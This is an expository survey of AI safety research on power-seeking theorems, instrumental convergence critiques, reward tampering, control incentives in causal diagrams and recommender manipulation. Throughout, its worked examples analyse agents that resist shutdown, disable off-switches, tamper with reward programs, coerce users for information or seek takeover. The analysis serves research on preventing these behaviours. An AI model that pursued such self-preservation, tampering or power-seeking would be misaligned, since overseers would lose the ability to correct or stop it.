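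The result depends on the distribution. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only one reward function, which gives one point for being shut down and nothing otherwise, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that shutdown "usually" has less POWER without first choosing a distribution.

### What the theorems prove

Their solution is to take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four final states: off, or one of three states in which it is still running. The rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, 6 give "off" the highest reward, and the agent lets itself be shut down. In the other 18, it avoids shutdown.

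Turner and colleagues say that one quantity is at least as large as another for "most" reward functions if, whatever set of rewards one starts with, at least as many of its shuffled versions make the first quantity larger as make the second larger. They shuffle distributions of reward functions in the same way.

State $s$ has at least as much POWER as state $s'$ for most reward functions if $s$ offers a copy of the options at $s'$; merely having more options does not guarantee this. Offering a copy means that one can swap pairs of states so that every future available at $s'$ that could be strictly best for some reward function turns into a future available at $s$. If a reward function gives $s'$ more POWER, exchanging the rewards of the swapped states produces one that gives $s$ more. Each reward function that favors $s'$ is therefore matched by a different one that favors $s$, so those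 favoring $s'$ cannot outnumber those favoring $s$.

A similar theorem covers actions. If one action leads to a copy of the options behind a second, the first is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled reward functions as the second. The theorem also requires that the agent can reach the states behind each action only by taking that action now. Otherwise it could take the second action and still reach the states behind the first later.

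Turner and colleagues concede that few environments satisfy these symmetries exactly, and that irregular randomness can break them. Their more widely applicable results concern agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Only the states these agents settle into affect that average, so the symmetry has to hold only among those states. Such agents tend not to settle in any particular state when others are available. They therefore tend to avoid entering a shutdown state, because they cannot leave it. In Pac-Man, for example, a move that leads straight to a ghost ends the game in one fixed configuration, while the other moves leave thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

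The claim that "optimal policies tend to seek POWER" is not true by definition, since the paper gives a counterexample. An agent chooses between a state with POWER 3/4, which can reach three final states, and a state with POWER 2/3, which can reach only two of those three. With independent random rewards, the best final state is one of the two shared ones with probability two thirds, and going through the higher-POWER state takes longer to reach it. The move that seeks more POWER is therefore optimal with probability only one third. This can happen because POWER depends on the average size of the gains, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it comes out ahead.

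An early version of the paper also reported that no graphical condition is both necessary and sufficient for an action to be favoured in this way. The final version omits that claim from its main text and list of results. It claims only sufficient conditions and gives the counterexample in an appendix. The early result concerned a graph of state transitions, in which each node is one complete situation and each arrow is a possible move. A causal influence diagram instead has one node for the whole variable $S_2$, however many situations that variable can represent. The early result therefore does not contradict the path criterion for control incentives, which applies to a different kind of graph.

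The theorems also depend on what counts as a state. Suppose the state includes a log of every action the agent has selected, and the log keeps growing after shutdown. Then no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, and every action opens a new branch of the same shape. With independent random rewards, all the actions available at any given moment, including shutdown, lead to equal POWER. A reward function over such states can reward any sequence of actions. Few designers would pick a goal at random from all these reward functions, but the case shows that the usual conclusion assumes rewards depend on how the world is rather than on how the agent behaved.

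### Tamper-proof agents are still in scope

The theorems do not require uncertainty about the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues point out that their key results apply to individual reward functions because a distribution can contain a single known reward function. They also hold the reward function fixed while the agent acts, so the proofs do not depend on an agent changing its own rewards.

A TI-ignoring agent that scores the future with its current reward function solves an ordinary planning problem at each step, so it is the kind of agent the power-seeking theorems are about. The planning problem can have all the symmetries that favour staying alive, so the theorems can still apply even if the agent provably gains nothing by tampering. However, the theorems concern processes that run forever, whereas the gridworld episodes have a last step. A modeller can handle this by adding a clock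 to the state, but then has to check the symmetry conditions on the larger state graph.

The theorems are also limited when applied to a known reward function. They show only that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the shuffled versions of that function, leaving aside ties, and the function itself may not be in that half. For example, a tamper-proof agent rewarded for being switched off will switch itself off. To predict what the diamond-delivering agent will do, one still has to work through its own rewards and probabilities.

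### From most goals to the goals agents have

This gap between "most goals" and the goals of a particular agent is central to the philosophical criticism of instrumental convergence. Omohundro's argument about basic drives helped to establish that idea, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in its standard form. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in Bostrom's statement. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would help to realise a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. The first claim does not establish the second. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

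Thorstad adds that arguments for catastrophe need a third, much stronger claim: that agents will pursue power enough to permanently disempower humanity. Most people seek a salary, for example, but few rob banks and hardly any try to rule the world. In his view, the theorems of Turner and colleagues concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and do not establish this stronger claim. The step from there to taking resources from others is a conjecture in their paper, and he finds no extended argument for it.

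The two sides disagree less on this point than the tone of the debate suggests. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. POWER measures how well an agent can achieve goals, so an agent could seek it to help people.

Thorstad's objection to the shuffling of rewards is more basic. An agent that assigns 3 to being shut down and at most 2 to every other state acts on those values, even though most shuffled versions of them favour staying on. The shuffled versions would matter to its behaviour only if training could easily have produced them instead. Thorstad compares this with his own preference for helping an old lady across the road over robbing her. There are many more crimes he could commit against her than ways to help, so most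 shuffled versions of his preferences favour crime, but it is hardly luck that he is not a criminal. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a related complaint that the theorems ignore the judgement of the people who design a system.

That objection seems right about forecasting, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They note that some of the shuffled reward functions may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. But the objection doesn't apply to the control incentive in the diamond example, which does not depend on counting goals. That agent has a reason to stay on because of its own reward function and chance of being stopped.

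Thorstad also proposes a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. He argues that either designers can neutralise the threat by telling agents about Dreamland, or sophisticated agents would treat all its states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

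Dreamland would not work as a safety measure for an agent rewarded for diamonds, because it contains no diamonds. An agent in Dreamland is also still running and making choices, so Dreamland is not quite a shutdown state with extra detail. But the thought experiment shows that the vote depends on giving different states unrelated rewards. Real goals usually treat many situations as equivalent, which can change the count.

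Several of Thorstad's other objections concern how simple the modelled agents are. He thinks it is odd to suppose that a system could outwit humanity but have too little moral understanding to see why it should not. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is decent evidence that the model can recognise the moral objection, but much weaker evidence about how a system will act when it has a task, tools and a chance to resist shutdown. That question calls for experiments on trained models.

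The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would probably do. Thorstad reports that this method supports only a few convergent tendencies: to preserve options, to preserve current goals and to leave less of the future to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with. According to Clark, Gallow finds biases rather than guarantees, and does not find that such an agent is more likely than not to promote its own survival.

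This seems to conflict with the theorem about avoiding shutdown. That may be partly because Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as one terminal state with one reward. But the world continues after a machine is switched off, and an agent that cares about the world might prefer some of the futures in which it is off.

Clark's reply to Gallow considers goals individually rather than as a distribution. If a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, shutdown before the work is finished lowers how much of the goal it achieves. If the agent also treats that goal as settled and sees no benefit in correction, then anything that makes shutdown less likely, with everything else unchanged, is worth something to it. The argument is sound but comes close to restating its premises, and its contribution is to make them explicit. It also shows that the agent would favor making shutdown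 less likely, whereas the definition of a control incentive does not specify a direction.

It doesn't supply a size, and Clark concedes that a direction without a magnitude is not a prediction. He also uses "incentive" more strictly than Everitt and colleagues do. For him, an agent has an incentive to reduce human control only if some available action would reduce it at a net gain. If no such action would yield a net gain, he calls what remains a "regret". The agent that delivers its diamond despite a one-in-five chance of shutdown has an instrumental control incentive on the switch in Everitt and colleagues' sense, but only a regret in Clark's.

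Other researchers have tried to extend the theorems beyond perfectly optimal agents. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a chapter that extends the theory to learned policies. Clark describes two further results. Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar tendencies hold for a broad class of decision procedures whose goals can be redirected. Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent which learns some goal consistent with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Krakovna and Kramar's result comes closer to Thorstad's question about which goals training could produce, but it is a mathematical argument with its own assumptions, not an experiment.

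### Options that cannot be ranked by power

Even if most goals favour power, it may be unclear which of two options offers more of it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines this with decision trees, which branch at choices and chance events and end in final outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility over these outcomes, so the analysis doesn't assume that it collects reward at every time step. The utilities are random, and swapping those of any two outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is. Tarsney concludes that there is at least some truth in calling power a convergent goal, but he also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank every pair of options.

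An invented example with five possible outcomes shows how two options can lack a clear ranking. The safe option guarantees the agent a choice between two outcomes, which could be any of ten possible pairs. The gamble may let the agent choose freely among all five, but if the gamble fails, the agent gets one at random. The best outcome is worth 1, the value of the second-best varies, and the other three are worth 0.

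| Value of second-best outcome | Gamble succeeds with probability 50% | Gamble succeeds with probability 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | safe option better for 7 pairs of 10 | gamble better for 6 pairs of 10 |
| 0.1 | gamble better for 6 pairs of 10 | gamble better for 6 pairs of 10 |

At even odds, an agent that values its second-best outcome almost as much as its best should usually take the safe option, while an agent that cares almost entirely about one outcome should usually gamble. We therefore cannot say which option is better for most goals without knowing which kind of agent is more common. When the gamble is almost certain to succeed, both kinds should usually take it.

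The right-hand column fits Tarsney's other main conclusion, that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In ordinary situations an agent gives up some abilities to gain others, and we need to know its goals to predict which ones. An agent that can obtain almost everything has to give up little.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines power as a partial order over states. One state is at least as powerful as another if every future the agent could bring about from the second is also available from the first. Equivalently, the first is at least as good for every possible utility function, so the definition needs no distribution over goals. But it leaves many pairs of states unranked, such as being wealthy but unable to leave the house and being poor but able to travel, because each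 offers options that the other lacks. Turner and colleagues' POWER is one way to turn this partial order into a number. Oberman shows that all such measures agree on the pairs that the partial order ranks, so the choice of distribution can change the ranking only of the remaining pairs. He therefore regards that choice as the weak point of the power-seeking theorems.

### When seeking power pays

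Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the standard versions of the argument that power-seeking AI is a risk, but he now thinks he left instrumental convergence too vague. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he sets out the conditions that must hold before an AI "goes rogue", his term for seeking power in a problematic and unintended way.

Some of his prerequisites concern agency. The system has to act on plans and stick with them long enough to complete them. It needs to understand the world well enough to recognise a route to power, and its search for plans has to include that route. Other prerequisites concern motivation. The system must care at least a little about the consequences of its actions, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into more computers, but it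 might not have time. The diagram analysis included a simple case of this, in which an agent has no reason to control its off-switch at the last step of an episode.

The prerequisites that he thinks people analyse too little concern incentives. Carlsmith compares the agent's best rogue option with its best alternative. If $q$ is the probability that the rogue option succeeds, one can put his comparison roughly as

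$$q\,V_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,V_{\text{failure}} - C > V_{\text{alternative}},$$

where $C$ is how much the agent dislikes what it would have to do along the way. Suppose success is worth 100 to the agent, failure is worth 0, and it has no objection to the means. If the best alternative is worth 40, going rogue pays once $q$ exceeds 0.4. If the alternative is worth 90, $q$ has to exceed 0.9. If the agent also dislikes the means by 5 points, $q$ has to exceed 0.95. In all three cases power would be useful to the agent, so the fact of its usefulness doesn't tell us what the agent will do.

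This makes the third added condition much more precise and gives designers several things to change. They can make success less likely or failure worse, which Carlsmith calls option control. They can also train the system to dislike the means or to be satisfied with the alternative, which he calls motivation control. He thinks researchers have focused too much on the extremes, such as a system that is safe with any amount of power or safeguards that work however bad its motives are. People obey the law partly out of conscience and partly because physical barriers limit what they can do.

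The comparison is much simpler for a system that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Then $q$ is close to 1, and the agent can probably find a route it does not object to, so $C$ is close to 0. The choice then depends on whether having taken over is better than the best alternative, and even a slight instrumental benefit could be enough to make it better. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk get much of their force from assuming such a system. He finds it disturbingly plausible that a superintelligent system could have this advantage if progress is very fast, but far from obvious, because other capable AIs would already exist and could help contain it.

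Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. In both analyses, instrumental convergence predicts behavior most clearly for agents that could gain nearly complete power. For weaker agents, its predictions depend on their particular goals and circumstances.

### What a causal influence diagram can derive

An incentive to resist shutdown, or a tendency to seek power, cannot be "formally derived" from a causal influence diagram without further premises. Although the path criterion is a theorem, it can only rule out a control incentive when the path is missing, or show that the graph admits one when the path is present.

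A control incentive does not imply power-seeking, because two environments can share a diagram but differ in which action seeks power. Suppose an agent first goes left or right and then makes one more move. In one environment, going right leads to a choice of ten final states and going left leads to a dead end. In the other, the two sides are swapped. Both have the same causal influence diagram, with the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, so no test that uses only the diagram could distinguish them. But for most reward functions, going right seeks more POWER in the first environment and less in the second. Splitting the state into variables such as an off-switch and a battery shows more about what affects what, but the diagram still doesn't record how many options each value leaves open.

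The stronger result, that the state as a whole must carry a control incentive unless all the agent's moves are equally good, also requires some moves to be better than others, which the graph does not show. The direction of Clark's argument about shutdown likewise depends on assumptions about the agent's goal. These derivations are legitimate as long as their assumptions are explicit. For an off-switch, one would have to add that shutdown reduces the agent's reward, that disabling the switch reduces it by less, and that the agent can find a way to disable the switch and will do so.

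## Where tampering and power-seeking depend on each other

In the diamond example, the agent's incentive to raise its own reward could disappear while its incentive to disable the off-switch remained, because the example had no arrow between the reward parameter and the switch. In a real machine, tampering can give an agent a reason to seek power, control of the world can give it a reason to tamper, and a single action can both tamper with the reward and gain power.

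### Protecting a tampered reward

An agent that has raised its own reward will lose the increase if someone shuts it down or repairs the reward program. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that such an agent would have an incentive to preserve itself and to gain power and resources, in order to keep receiving maximal rewards. They add that tampering combined with self-preservation is the optimal strategy for maximising reward, if it is feasible.

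*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), the source cited for that result, considers an advanced agent that has to learn its goal while planning in an unfamiliar environment. Suppose the designers send the agent a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because every reward the agent has received is also one that somebody sent.

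Even a small suspicion that reward is for the signal itself could be enough to lead an agent to tamper. Suppose an agent gives 99% probability to the "world" hypothesis, that reward is for the task, and 1% to the "signal" hypothesis, that reward is for the number that arrives. While the agent leaves the signal alone, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so by Bayes' rule their relative probabilities never change. After a million rewards, the agent still gives the signal hypothesis 1%.

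The agent can settle the question by interfering with the signal once. Say it has 100 rounds left and earns 1 point a round for doing the task. If the signal hypothesis is true, interfering earns 10 points a round, or 1,000 in total. If it is false, the agent loses one round and then earns 99. The expected total from trying is

$$0.01 \times 1000 + 0.99 \times 99 \approx 108,$$

compared with 100 for never trying. With these numbers, the experiment is worthwhile whenever the signal hypothesis has a probability above about 0.11%. If interfering were expensive or the designers would respond by ending the episode, the agent would need to be more confident.

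Cohen and colleagues argue that their conclusion follows from a few assumptions. *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary on the technology blog Towards AI, includes two of them. One, about the range of actions open to the agent, fails for a system restricted to a few simple actions, but internet access could make many complex ones possible. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in any game that it is possible to win. This assumption extends the argument from tampering to power, because the people who want to repair the reward program are the suboptimal opponent. In a popular article on the news site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

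Why would an agent that already receives the maximum reward want anything more? Suppose it gets 1 point a step, discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99, and faces a chance $\varepsilon$ of permanent interruption at every step. Its expected total is

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

| Chance of interruption per step | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 |
| 0.01% | 99.0 |
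| 0 | 100 |

This agent always benefits from more security and has no other use for its resources, whereas a diamond-delivering agent has to divide its resources between protection and diamonds. But the gains shrink quickly. Reducing the risk from 0.01% to zero adds about one point, and a conflict with humanity that carried even a modest risk of defeat would lose the agent more than that. The strong conclusion therefore holds only if the agent is almost certain to win, the same condition that Carlsmith and Tarsney reached by different arguments.

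The argument also applies only to agents that plan to maximise the reward they will receive. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses the objection that trained systems may not optimise reward. Training might instead reinforce habits or other goals that happened to earn reward. The argument doesn't apply to a current-reward-function agent either, for a different reason. Such an agent scores possible futures with a program it already has, so it doesn't need to guess from a signal what the reward was for. If that program takes camera images as input, however, a similar ambiguity arises over whether the reward is for the scene or the image.

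Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including agents that care only about the near future, agents that imitate people, and risk-averse agents, but they have concerns about each.

### What tampering adds in the off-switch example

If the agent in the diamond example raises its reward to 10 per diamond, it loses 20 points instead of 2 when it is shut down before rounds 2 and 3. Multiplying every reward by ten changes no decision, so the larger loss gives the agent more reason to resist only relative to other losses that the tampering doesn't change.

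Suppose the agent can raise the parameter without giving anything up, and the change takes effect from round 2. In round 1, it can either deliver a diamond at the old rate of 1 point or disable the switch. Disabling the switch gives up that point but prevents an average loss of $20p$ points, where $p$ is the chance that a working switch stops the agent. It therefore raises the agent's expected score whenever $p$ is above 0.05. Without tampering, the threshold was 0.5. If the diamond in round 1 were also worth 10 points, the threshold would return to 0.5.

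Tampering also gives the agent a reason to resist repair. If the overseers let it run but restore the parameter to 1, it earns 2 points in the last two rounds instead of 20. The agent therefore has two reasons to control the people who could repair the parameter or shut the agent down.

A current-reward-function agent has neither of these extra reasons. It scores later diamonds at 1 point each whatever happens to the parameter, so it loses nothing if the parameter is restored. Removing the tampering incentive therefore improves safety, but the agent still has the reason that comes from the task, because it loses 2 points if it is shut down. Bengio and colleagues also regard self-preservation and power-seeking as likely outcomes of innocuous goals, so even on their account, preventing tampering would remove only one cause of these behaviors.

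### Reward hardware as a resource

"Embedded agency" refers to the problems that arise because an agent is part of the environment it acts on. Everitt and colleagues note that reward tampering can be seen as one of these problems, since people often think of the reward process as part of the agent. The privacy assumption removes every arrow from the reward parameters to the state of the world, but in the machine those parameters are stored in a memory chip, which takes up space, uses electricity and could store something else.

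Suppose a delivery robot keeps its reward program and its maps in the same memory. It could deliver three diamonds instead of two in the later rounds by overwriting the reward program with a more detailed map. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function will keep guiding it, so it expects 3 points instead of 2 and overwrites the program. In the next round, its reward parameters are fragments of a map, so it may do anything. A TI-considering agent would foresee this and either leave the program alone or copy it first.

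The TI-ignoring agent here has a control incentive on its reward parameters. If we keep its decision fixed but restore the old contents of the memory, the map disappears and the expected total falls from 3 to 2. The agent tampers to do its task better, not to get a higher score from the new parameters.

A modeller could remove this incentive from the reward parameters without changing the robot, by giving the memory its own node with one arrow to the reward parameters and another to the later state of the world. The reward parameters would then affect the state only through the agent's actions, so the privacy assumption would hold and the TI-ignoring agent would have no control incentive on the parameters. It would have a control incentive on the memory instead, and would still overwrite the program. To rule out this kind of tampering, a designer has to check for incentives on everything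 that determines the reward function.

The reward process can also affect the rest of the world through the people who watch it. If the overseers see the total reward on a screen and never use the off-switch while it is high, then raising the parameter to 10 in the diamond example guarantees that the agent keeps running. A current-reward-function agent still scores each diamond at 1 point, so it expects 2 points from raising the parameter and $1 + 2(1-p)$ from delivering a diamond in round 1. When $p$ is 0.6, these come to 2 and 1.8, so the agent tampers with the reward program to keep the overseers from switching it off.

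Hardware can also weaken the assumption that the reward function is uninformative. When a diagram includes unknown facts about how the world works, Everitt and colleagues require that these facts and the implemented reward function have no common cause. A careless manufacturer could be a common cause if it made both the robot's motors and its memory, because an error in the reward parameters would then be evidence that the motors may fail. A TI-considering agent could use that evidence, so it might have a reason to disturb the reward program as a test.

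### Learning from the user

Direct learning agents infer the intended reward from the user's data, and counterfactual agents use the reward function that would have resulted from a fixed safe policy. Both designs aim for what Stuart Armstrong and colleagues call "uninfluenceable" learning, in which the agent's actions don't change the expected result of learning about the reward function.

For direct learning, Everitt and colleagues adapt their three assumptions to the user's data. The data must not directly affect the state or the reward, and must not reveal how the state will change. Every path from the data to reward then passes through the agent's later actions, so the data can help the agent only by informing those actions. The agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is therefore to make it more informative. This is a weaker guarantee than TI-ignoring agents offer.

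The remaining incentive can be dangerous. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants diamonds or rocks. Delivering the right kind earns 1 point a round and the wrong kind loses 1, so guessing averages zero points. If the agent asks politely, the user takes six of the episode's ten rounds to answer, which leaves four to earn reward, whereas forcing an answer takes one round and leaves nine.

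Whether the agent uses force or politeness, it has an even chance of ending up collecting diamonds. Since neither choice changes the odds, the learning process is uninfluenceable in Armstrong's sense. But force is worth 9 points and politeness 4. The definition constrains what the agent learns on average, but not how fast or by what means it learns.

People under pressure also give unreliable answers. If a forced answer is correct with probability $r$ and the agent acts on it, the nine rounds are worth $9(2r-1)$ points, which exceeds 4 only when $r$ is above about 72%. An agent that understood this might prefer to ask politely. But a direct learning agent cannot learn from experience how reliable the user's data is, because it never observes the intended reward. The designer has to specify a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each piece of data under each possible reward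 function. One proposal assumes that users act roughly rationally in pursuing the task, but Everitt and colleagues note that this does not describe data the agent has tampered with. An agent that treated forced answers as ordinary ones would expect the full 9 points.

The designer's prior over reward functions also affects whether the agent uses force. If the agent gives a 50% chance to reward functions under which hurting the user loses 20 points, force has an expected loss of 10 points and a gain of 5, so the agent asks politely instead. That protection disappears if the prior includes only reward functions about rocks and diamonds.

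Counterfactual agents don't need a specified likelihood. If the way users correct the agent is stable and learnable, the agent can estimate what the user would have done under the safe policy. But it too has an incentive to gather information, here about how the user makes corrections, and could have reason to experiment on the user to get it.

Both designs can also ignore a correction the user makes. A direct learning agent disregards data it judges uninformative. This helps if the data is wrong, but it is dangerous if the likelihood function is wrong. A counterfactual agent disregards corrections the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, a user who sees a robot break a vase may tell it to value vases. If the safe policy was to stand next to the user and do nothing, the vase would not have broken and the user would not have corrected the robot, so the robot may keep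 breaking vases. The user has then lost a means of control, even though the agent never tried to take it away.

As a compromise, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to its learning process. The agent can then plan for corrections but has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process. If learning goes badly, the user can install a process that always returns the current reward function.

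### Influence without an incentive

Each problem so far has involved an incentive that an analyst could find with the right diagram, but an agent can also change something it has no incentive to control. This limit of incentive analysis became clear in an exchange about the content recommender. Carey and colleagues proposed redesigning the recommender to maximise the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions.

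Koen Holtman, who works on a related method, gave an example in which the redesign helps. A site suggests five posts in a row, and a user leaves after not clicking on one. Users click on each cat post with probability 50%. They click on a first panda post with probability 40%, but reading it makes them like pandas enough to click on every later one. The panda sequence gets $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ clicks on average, and the cat sequence about 0.97. A system that predicts clicks from users' original opinions shows cats, because it ignores the change in opinion and predicts only about 0.66 clicks for pandas.

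*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how the redesign can fail. Its example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to get them to buy expensive items. A longsword and a flashy, more expensive weapon are equally useful, and new players know this. If a new player loses to an expert with the flashy weapon, the player overrates it and buys one. The redesigned system predicts what the player would buy given their original ranking of the weapons, but with everything else as it is after the match.

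The redesign works if the flashy weapon is also a sword, because the player then learns the same skills from either opponent. Only the ranking differs, and resetting it removes the difference in predicted purchases. If the flashy weapon is a mace, the player also starts learning to use one.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | sword | weapons equal | longsword |
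| Mace | mace | mace better | mace |
| Mace, with the ranking reset | mace | weapons equal | never observed |

The redesigned system has to predict the last row, which never occurs in its data. Two different predictors are perfectly accurate for the first two rows. One predicts that players buy whichever weapon they rank higher, or the cheaper one if they rank them equally. The other predicts that they buy the weapon they have learned to use. With the second predictor, resetting the ranking makes no difference, and the system keeps choosing opponents with maces.

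More data may not solve this, because the combination in the last row might occur only among unusual players, such as an artist who doesn't notice the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of every player on the artist. Armstrong and Gorman expect that when the variable being reset shares information with variables that aren't reset, the redesign will generally either fail to remove the manipulation or make the system unpredictable.

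Carey and colleagues had already warned about such proxies. They suggested a click predictor that assumes posts have independent effects, or one trained by showing each user a single post. Holtman replied that the independence assumption is false in practice and that showing each user only one post would severely limit the training data.

Everitt accepted the criticism on behalf of the original researchers, agreeing that an agent may still influence a variable as a side effect when it has no control incentive on it. He said that the concept captures the agent's instrumental goals. The critique was one reason for changing the name to "instrumental control incentive". In the paper that introduced the new name, Everitt and colleagues explain that control of the variable is a tool for achieving utility.

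Armstrong replied that the problem was worse than side effects, because when two variables share information, the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected one. The mace example supports him. The second predictor creates a control incentive on the player's skill, which leads to the same choice of opponent as a control incentive on the ranking would. The new name describes the incentives more accurately but doesn't protect the player any better.

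Carey later defined a separate concept for influence of any kind, the impact incentive. It compares the value of a variable $W$ under optimal policies with its value under some baseline policy $\pi'$, such as showing posts that change nobody's opinions. Given a distance measure $\delta$ and a threshold $c$, there is an impact incentive on $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(W_{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\right] > c$$

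for some values $\varepsilon$ of the outside variables. The definition asks whether acting optimally moves $W$ away from the baseline and ignores whether the move contributes to utility. For example, the most persuasive videos may be the ones users would have clicked on anyway. A system that shows them changes people's preferences without gaining anything from the change.

The graphical test is correspondingly easier to meet. A graph admits an impact incentive on $W$ if the decision has directed paths to both $W$ and a utility node, even if $W$ is not on the path to utility. No policy can change $W$ without the first path. If the second is missing, all policies are equally good, so the baseline is already optimal and the agent need not depart from it. Whenever the decision has a path to utility, the graph therefore admits an impact incentive on every variable downstream of the decision. When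 an agent's actions have wide effects, the test can rule out an impact incentive for very few variables.

An agent can damage its reward function as a side effect of pursuing its task. In the gridworld with parameter tiles, suppose both parameters are correct and the shortest route for the diamond crosses the diamond-parameter tile. This route would put the diamond in the goal area for the last 6 steps of the episode, and a detour would put it there for the last 5. A TI-ignoring agent expects 6 points from the short route and takes it. Crossing the tile changes the diamond parameter to −1, so the agent then keeps the diamond out of the goal area, and the intended reward is 0.

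The agent had no instrumental control incentive on the parameter, since changing it did not contribute to the 6 points. If we treat the choice of route as a single decision and compare it with standing still, there is an impact incentive, because the best plan changes the parameter. A TI-considering agent would foresee the result and take the detour. An agent that gathers resources and rearranges more of its surroundings will have more chances to cause such accidents, so incentives to control the world can lead an agent to break its reward function even when it has nothing to gain from doing so.

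A penalty for altering the reward function would prevent this accident but could bring back the incentive to avoid correction. With a penalty of 3 points for any change, the short route is worth 3 and the detour 5, so the agent avoids the tile. Carey notes, however, that penalising an agent's impact on a variable gives it a control incentive on that variable, because it gains by keeping the variable near the baseline. In the earlier gridworld example, where the parameters started out wrong, the TI-ignoring agent expected 7 points from the route past the user and 5 from the route around. The same penalty lowers the value of the route past the user to 4, because the user's correction also changes the reward function. The agent therefore walks around the user and collects rocks.

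## Designs that remove incentives to control parts of the world

Penalising an agent for changing a variable gives it a reason to control that variable. A designer can instead leave the variable out of the agent's calculation of reward, so that the agent gains nothing by changing it. Several designs do this by cutting some paths from the agent's decision to its reward. They must leave other paths in place, because an agent that cannot affect its reward has no reason to do its task.

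### A recommender that earns predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts still affect the user's later opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the new utility node, so the graph admits no control incentive on them.

In the earlier example with invented click numbers, a calm user clicks on 3 political posts or 4 apolitical ones. If the model predicts this correctly, the recommender shows apolitical posts and the user stays calm. The site gets 4 clicks, whereas political posts would have agitated the user and produced 8.

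This works only if engineers train the click model on suitable data. Suppose they use records of people who were agitated after weeks of reading political posts. The model then learns to predict 8 clicks for political posts, and the recommender shows them even though its diagram has no path through opinions. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the model to predict what the original user would click, without the effects of earlier posts.

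The click model also goes out of date. If a user takes up gardening, the recommender has no incentive to show gardening posts until someone retrains the model. But retraining on recent clicks creates a new causal path: today's posts change the user's opinions, which change the clicks, which change the model that scores tomorrow's posts. A recommender that plans several days ahead could then benefit from agitating users again. To prevent this, it would have to score future posts with its current click model, much as a current-reward-function agent uses its current reward function.

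### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop a general method for agents that act over many steps. They divide the state of the world into a robust part, $S_t$, and a delicate part, $Z_t$. A variable is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action.

A reward can be hard to write because there may be no acceptable ranking of, for example, people's political views, or because the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking they want. Punishing an agent for modifying its reward program may fail, because the modified program may no longer include the punishment. Designers may also want an agent to leave a variable alone because the law forbids deliberate influence on it, as it can with the market price of an asset, or because another agent uses the variable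 as a measure of performance.

Leaving $Z_t$ out of the reward function isn't enough to remove the incentive to control it, because $Z_t$ can still affect the robust state, as the off-switch does in the diamond example.

A path-specific objective counts only the part of an action's effect on reward that does not pass through the delicate state. The agent calculates it as follows:

1. Take a default action $\bar a$, and assume some policy $\pi$ for all later steps.
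2. Work out the values that the delicate variables would have after the default action. Call these $Z_{\bar a}$.
3. For each available action $a$, predict the rest of the future with the delicate variables held at $Z_{\bar a}$.
4. Add up the reward in each predicted future and choose the action with the highest expected total.

In symbols, the agent chooses $a$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}\right].$$

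The formal definition also subtracts the utility of the default action. This doesn't affect the choice, because it takes the same amount from every option.

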